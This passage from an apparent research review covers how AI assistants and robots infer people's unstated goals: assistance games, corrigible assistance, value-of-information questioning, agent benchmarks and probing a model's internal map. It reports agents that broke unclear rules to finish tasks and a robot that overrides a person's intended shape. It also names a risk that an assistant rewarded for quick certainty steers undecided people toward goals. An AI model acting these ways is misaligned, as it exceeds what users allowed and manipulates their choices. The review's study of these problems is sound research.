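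Xie and colleagues' results suggest a different weakness from the one critics usually describe. In this game, GPT-5.4 used a belief well once it had one but was poor at inferring one from behaviour. Inferring goals also means working out a state of mind from behaviour. But a program that updates numerical estimates of its opponent's next move is not much like a person, and a model trained mostly on text about people may be better at interpreting them.

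Stronger models may also tend to infer too much. *NormGym* (2026) tested whether models can work out 50 unstated rules of behaviour, such as how a queue forms, by interacting with others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found the main rule for one type of queue, which was to join at the end and move up when the space ahead was free. But across the full test, it often stated four or more rules when there was only one to find, and some of the models' extra rules were unsupported or contradictory. The test covered norms rather than goals, but an assistant with the same habit might see purposes in things that somebody did for no particular reason.

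### Finding the aim of a game

Several of these gaps may already have closed, because none of the tests included the leading models of late 2026. A related ability improved quickly that year on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions, in which players must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all the games and the best AI models scored under 1%. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up.

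The models had to discover an objective that nobody had told them, so AI can work towards some unstated goals. But a game's objective is much easier to work out than a person's goal, because the player can try anything, the game shows when an attempt has succeeded, and the designer has fixed a single aim in advance. Someone trying to work out a colleague's goal usually has to watch whatever the colleague happens to do, and may never learn whether the guess was right.

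### Which kinds of goal inference match people?

Models come closest to people when a task states its rules and lists the possible answers. GPT-5 did better than the human participants at arranging events to produce a belief, and a small open model nearly matched a specialised program at recognising a complete plan. Models were still worse than people at choosing between similar goals after watching a video, and at predicting what a character would do next. By mid-2026, a method that made models consider what each character knew and wanted had reduced the gap in prediction to about eight points. Either gap may have closed by now.

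None of these studies measured how well people can state a stranger's goal without a list of options, which is the comparison that would matter most for an assistant, so we can't tell from GPT-4.1's score of 0.55 on that task how far behind people it was. The studies also provide little evidence about failed attempts, which toddlers handle easily. In the planning problems, every step shown to the models was one that the agent had taken towards its goal, and in WAGIBench people followed a script. *MindHelper* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, MindPower, that is closer to what the toddlers did. In its 590 examples, a robot watches a video of someone and has to correct a false belief or help with an unstated goal.

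In all of these tests, the correct answer came from a script, a program or the researchers' judgement. That makes the tests easy to mark, but it leaves out people whose goals are mixed or who haven't made up their minds. A model could match human performance on every test and still fail to identify what such people want.

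## What can asking, testing or looking inside add to watching?

A baker who can't tell which loaf a customer is pointing at can ask, or pick one up and see whether the customer nods. Most of the observers discussed so far could only watch. If the observed agent is an AI, researchers can also examine its internal workings.

### Helping as a game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes helping as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's goal, but only the person knows the goal. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as they play. Researchers now usually call this an *assistance game*.

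Suppose a robot watches a woman get coffee every morning and uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to learn her reward function. If it then adopted that function as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself every morning. In an assistance game, it would try to get coffee for her. Ordinary IRL also assumes that she acts as if the robot weren't there. But if she wants the robot to make coffee someday, she should slow down and show it where the spare beans are.

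In the paper's main example, a woman needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples.

| What she makes | Value to her | What the robot then makes | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
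| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

By making one of each, she loses 0.02 and gains 4.1. She should do this whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone working alone would have a reason to do so only at exactly 0.5. A robot that assumed she was working alone would wrongly conclude that she had no preference, though the mistake would do no harm here.

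The best strategy for each player depends on the other's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how to compute the best pair of strategies, but acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow the human's strategy. The computation is also hard, and for years researchers could solve only games with fewer than 20 possible goals.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a much larger game, in which it helps a player build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. A simulated player working alone completed 71% of the house with 200 building actions. With the assistant, the player used 158 actions, and together they completed 80%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

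In one game, the assistant built the walls too high. When the player broke one block, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. A passive observer wouldn't have had this evidence, because the player was reacting to the assistant's mistake. But the assistant could interpret the broken block only because it had trained with a model of how people build, and Laidlaw and colleagues consider it essential that such a model be accurate.

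### A robot that nobody can correct

An assistant that treats a person's actions only as steps in a task can become impossible to correct. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes out of blocks. They have stacked one block on another. If the person wants shape A, the next block has to go at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

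Suppose the robot thinks there is a 25% chance that the person wants A, and they do. They put a block at the side. Someone who wanted B would do this half the time, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of A only to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The robot still rates B as more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes B. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have rated B as even more likely. The person gets the wrong shape whatever they do, and however rational the robot assumes they are.

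Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address this by having the robot treat each action as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted shape B and knew the robot was watching would put the block on top, because only B needs a block there. The robot can therefore take a block at the side to mean A, and the person can now get either shape.

The remedy can make the robot do worse if people aren't signalling, as Milli and Dragan found with teaching. If three quarters of people want B and half of those carelessly start at the side, the new robot builds the wrong shape 37.5% of the time. The old robot always builds B, so it is wrong only 25% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the new robot is still better in one respect, because it gives people more control over the result. The robot could also ask which shape the person wants.

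### When is a question worth its cost?

Questions take time and can be annoying, so an assistant shouldn't ask about everything. Economists and statisticians have a standard rule for this, based on the *value of information*:

value of asking = average value of the best action after the answer − cost of the question

The assistant should ask a question when asking has a higher value than acting at once. For example, suppose a woman asks an assistant to buy her a train ticket to Newport, which could mean the station in Wales or the one in Essex. The right ticket has a value of 10 to her, the wrong one has a value of 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 1. If her answer is sure to show which station she means, asking has a value of 10 − 1 = 9.

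| Situation | Value of acting at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant is 80% sure that she means Wales | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | Ask |
| It is 95% sure | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 | Act |
| It is 95% sure, but a wrong ticket would lose her 40 | 9.5 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5 | Ask |
| It is 80% sure, and she can exchange a wrong ticket at a cost of 3 | 8 + 0.2 × (10 − 3) = 9.4 | Act |

A rule such as "ask if you are less than 90% sure" would get the last two cases wrong. So would a rule of asking whatever reduces uncertainty most, because some answers reduce uncertainty without changing what the assistant should do. Asking whether she is travelling for work, for example, is useful only if the answer helps to show which Newport she means.

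*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that makes this calculation in ordinary language. A language model suggests several things the user might mean and rates how well each fits the conversation so far. For each possible meaning, the assistant simulates the user's answer to a possible question, chooses the action it would then take, and estimates how much the user would like the result. It makes the same estimate for acting first and letting the user correct it.

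In a test with household tasks, this assistant satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences. A model trained specially to ask questions satisfied 44%, though it asked about five times as many. Even an assistant that always asked did about six points worse than this one. Language models played the users, though Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the test more realistic by making the assistant's model of the user different from the model playing the user. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found that weighing benefits against drawbacks did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules on four tasks, including medical diagnosis and booking flights.

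The timing of a question matters too. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research on office work showing that the effect of an interruption depends on when it comes. If an agent works alone for an hour, a question is also less useful after the agent has based most of its work on a guess.

### Do AI agents ask when they should?

Agents that don't make this calculation often fail to ask. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote six incomplete versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting file permissions or writing a report from access logs. Some versions made the goal, the background information or the rules ambiguous, and others left one of these out. One task originally asked for an exact count of the lines in a file. An ambiguous version asked for "a suitable summary", and another named the file without specifying what to produce.

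They tested five models, each with four *harnesses*, the software that manages a model's tools and the information it receives. Each combination attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent finished the intended task, kept to its rules, or did both.

| What the instructions lacked | Finished | Kept to the rules | Both | Estimated gain from questions (points) |
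|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Clear goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 6.6 |
| Any goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 24.1 |
| Clear background | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 6.6 |
| Key background | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 9.6 |
| Clear rules | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 3.1 |
| Any mention of the rules | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

On average, agents asked a question in about 14% of the runs with incomplete instructions, but nobody replied. To estimate how much replies would have helped, Huang and colleagues gave each run that included a question the average result that the same model and harness achieved with the complete instructions. This assumes that asking one question would have supplied all the missing information, so the estimates are probably too high.

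Agents did worst at noticing that they needed to ask about rules. An agent without a goal can't get far, so it has a reason to ask, but an agent that doesn't know the rules can finish the job and break them. The last row is partly unfair to the agents, because nobody can keep to a rule they have never heard of, though a careful worker might check before opening a file of passwords. The row for unclear rules is more worrying, because the agents had some warning and still finished many tasks in ways the user hadn't allowed.

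How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents using the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs, while the averages for the other three harnesses were between 8.5% and 10.7%. Developers may therefore be able to make agents ask more often without training a new model. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions as they put more effort into reasoning.

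*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) studies goals that people leave unstated because they are mistaken about what a system will do. For example, a customer asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from the current account and leaves the customer overdrawn.

Sikes and Sreedharan turned this problem into planning puzzles. Each model was given some of a person's goals and the plan the person expected the robot to follow, and had to name all the goals. None of the models asked a question without being told to. This is weak evidence about ordinary conversation, because the researchers had directly requested an answer. They then told the models to ask questions, and another language model played the person and answered them.

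The answers helped in some puzzles and not in others. In puzzles about stacking blocks, Google's Gemma 4 named exactly the right goals 13% of the time without questions and 42% with them. In puzzles about planetary rovers, the score of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 fell from 52% to 37%. After asking questions, Qwen included goals that the person didn't have in 36% of its answers, up from 11%. This was partly because the model playing the person sometimes made false statements, for instance that the robot's list of goals was complete. But it also often listed all the goals outright, and the models asking the questions still made mistakes. Those models were fairly small, so leading models may do better.

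### Answers need interpreting too

In the Newport example, the woman's answer settled the matter. Suppose instead that she misunderstands the question and gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. If she answers "Essex", the probability that she means Essex is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

The assistant was already 80% sure of Wales, so now it has no reason to prefer either ticket. If she answers "Wales", it buys the ticket it would have bought anyway. The question costs her 1 and, on average, doesn't improve the assistant's choice. The assistant therefore can't tell whether a question is worth asking unless it knows how reliable the answer will be. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant uses a model of the user for this, just as inverse planning uses a model of how people act.

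People's answers can also be wrong in a consistent direction. If the man with the biscuits asks for the tin to be closed only because his colleagues are listening, asking him again every day won't correct the mistake. The assistant still needs a normative assumption about when he is sincere.

People who share an assistant may have a reason to mislead it. Suppose a heating system sets an office to the average of the temperatures three people request. Two want 18°C and the third wants 21°C. If everyone is honest, the office is set to 19°C, but if the third person asks for 27°C, she gets the 21°C she wants. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a version of this problem in which people demonstrate their preferences by making choices they have to live with, which makes lying less attractive. If she had to spend a morning at 27°C to support her claim,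 she might prefer to tell the truth.

People also leave out details when they say what they want. Somebody who asks a robot for oatmeal hasn't said whether to use milk or water, and few people want to answer a long list of questions first. The robot could learn some of these details by starting to help and watching what the person does next.

### Arranging for a revealing choice

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that looks for situations in which a person's next action will reveal the most about their goal. The robot predicts the next action under each possible goal, then adds up how much the predictions differ between every pair of goals. If four possible meals each call for a different next step, the predictions differ for all six pairs, and the person's next step will identify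 the meal. If all four call for water next, the predictions are the same for every pair, and the robot learns nothing from that step.

The robot then tries to create such a situation while still being useful. Suppose the cook could be making a salad or a stew, which share many vegetables. The robot fetches the rest of the shared ingredients but doesn't put any of them into a container. The cook now has little left to do except add the kale to the bowl or the pan, and the robot can tell from that choice which dish the cook is making.

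In simulations with 30 recipes that took 18.7 steps on average, the robot and the simulated cook needed 0.7 extra steps. A robot that concentrated on gaining information needed 7.0 extra, partly because it fetched specific ingredients too early. A third, which worked mainly from its best guess about the recipe, needed 11.0 extra.

Ghose and colleagues also tried the method in hide-and-seek between two real robots, one controlled by a person. The seeker came into view to make the hider flee towards a revealing spot, then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went. It caught the hider in 27 moves on average, while a seeker that only tried to get closer took 24 more moves.

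Neither study had outside participants. A researcher played the cook in two demonstrations, and a researcher controlled the hider along a route chosen in advance. The results show that the planning works when people behave as the robot predicts, but they don't show how often ordinary people behave that way. Ghose and colleagues also assume that people make no mistakes, never change their goal, and want something on the robot's list.

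#### Talking while inferring

In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) recruited participants to test a robot that both talks and infers goals. A person and a robot build a structure from coloured pieces. Each has a picture of how the structure should look from their own side, and neither can see the other's picture. For each picture the person might have, a language model predicts what they would do and compares this with what they have done. The robot uses the result to plan and to discuss suggestions with its partner. A separate program rejects any move that is physically impossible.

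The five participants, all graduate students, needed an average of 5.2 steps with this robot and 6.4 with a version that could talk but did not estimate their picture. Their average trust score was 68.6 before the experiment, 84.9 for the first robot and 81.1 for the second. With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance. Both robots could talk, so the comparison tests what inference adds to conversation. The experiment had no version that inferred goals without talking. The robot also had only four possible pictures to consider.

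A third robot had learned by reinforcement learning, with a partner program that didn't behave like a person. In simulation, two such programs completed the structure every time, in five steps on average. But only one of the five people finished it with this robot, and the other four gave up in frustration.

#### Creating the goal that the robot is trying to find

A robot that acts to learn someone's goal may change that goal, just as an assistant's suggestions may shape what kind of holiday Alice wants. Suppose the cook hasn't decided between salad and stew and tends to use whatever is nearest. If the robot fetches the pan first, the cook puts the kale in it, and the robot becomes confident that the goal was stew all along.

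Ghose and colleagues' robot prefers actions that suit many goals, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Neither their method nor the original assistance game can represent the problem, because both treat the person's goal as fixed from the start. A robot could check for it by varying which item it fetches first. If the cook makes stew when the pan arrives first and salad when the bowl does, the choice reveals little about what the cook wanted beforehand. The risk is greater if developers reward an assistant for becoming certain quickly, since the fastest way to do that may be to steer an undecided person toward a particular goal.

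### Reading an AI's map

If the observed agent is a language model, researchers can record its *activations*, the numbers it computes while it works. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with the small model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through mazes. The model could see the whole maze as text and moved one step at a time towards a goal square.

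Its behaviour alone was hard to interpret. It made more wrong moves in larger and more complicated mazes, which could mean it was losing track of the goal or of the maze. It also seemed attracted to keys. When a maze contained a key but no door, the model picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key.

To find out how the model represented the maze, Arghal and colleagues trained a much smaller network, called a *probe*, to work out from the model's activations what was in each square. The probe was right about 70 to 75% of the time. On average, it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their real positions, but it often missed walls.

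They then calculated the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. These moves look more like the detour of the student who didn't know which food truck was round the corner than like a failure to pursue the goal. Observers had to infer the student's belief and desire from the same walk, but here the researchers had separate evidence about the belief.

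This evidence is weaker than it appears. Across all moves, the model's choices fitted the decoded map 82.5% of the time, less often than they fitted the real maze. Arghal and colleagues think this is because the probe had to give a single position for the goal when the model represented that position only vaguely. When they allowed several possible positions, the decoded maps fitted more moves than the real maze did, but allowing more positions also makes any move more likely to count as a fit. Some of the agreement is also due to chance, because in an open maze two of the four directions are often equally good.

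They also looked for plans. A probe identified the model's next move 42% of the time before the model had reasoned and 66% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% by guessing. Probes could rarely recover a longer plan, and the best of them got the next five moves all right only 7% of the time. The map, by contrast, became harder to read after reasoning, as the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75% to 60%, so the findings depend on when researchers probe the model.

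### Does internal evidence break ties?

In principle, looking inside a system can reveal what its behaviour can't. The two medical systems described earlier prescribed the same treatment in every recorded case but would choose different treatments for patients taking a second drug. If researchers could read which causal model a system had learned, they could predict its choice before any such patient arrived.

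But researchers have to interpret this evidence too. Arghal and colleagues could train their probe because they knew what was in every square, but nobody has similar labels for a model's unknown goals. Locating the goal square with the probe also doesn't show that the model was trying to reach it. A model instructed to stay away from that square would also need to represent its position.

A stronger test is to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with ones from a maze in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. This affected the model's moves only when they changed every layer at once, at particular points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where the probe had read the map had no effect. The probe may therefore have found information that the model holds but doesn't use at those points, so the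 researchers leave the question of cause and effect open.

Even a complete account of the mechanism might not settle what to call a goal. Suppose researchers traced the model's attraction to keys to the many games in its training text where keys are worth having. They would know why the model went towards keys and could predict when it would do so again. They could still describe the attraction as a second goal or as a habit that gets in the way of the first, as with the man's pleasure in biscuits. In the maze, the researchers had set the task, so they could reasonably call the attraction a distraction.
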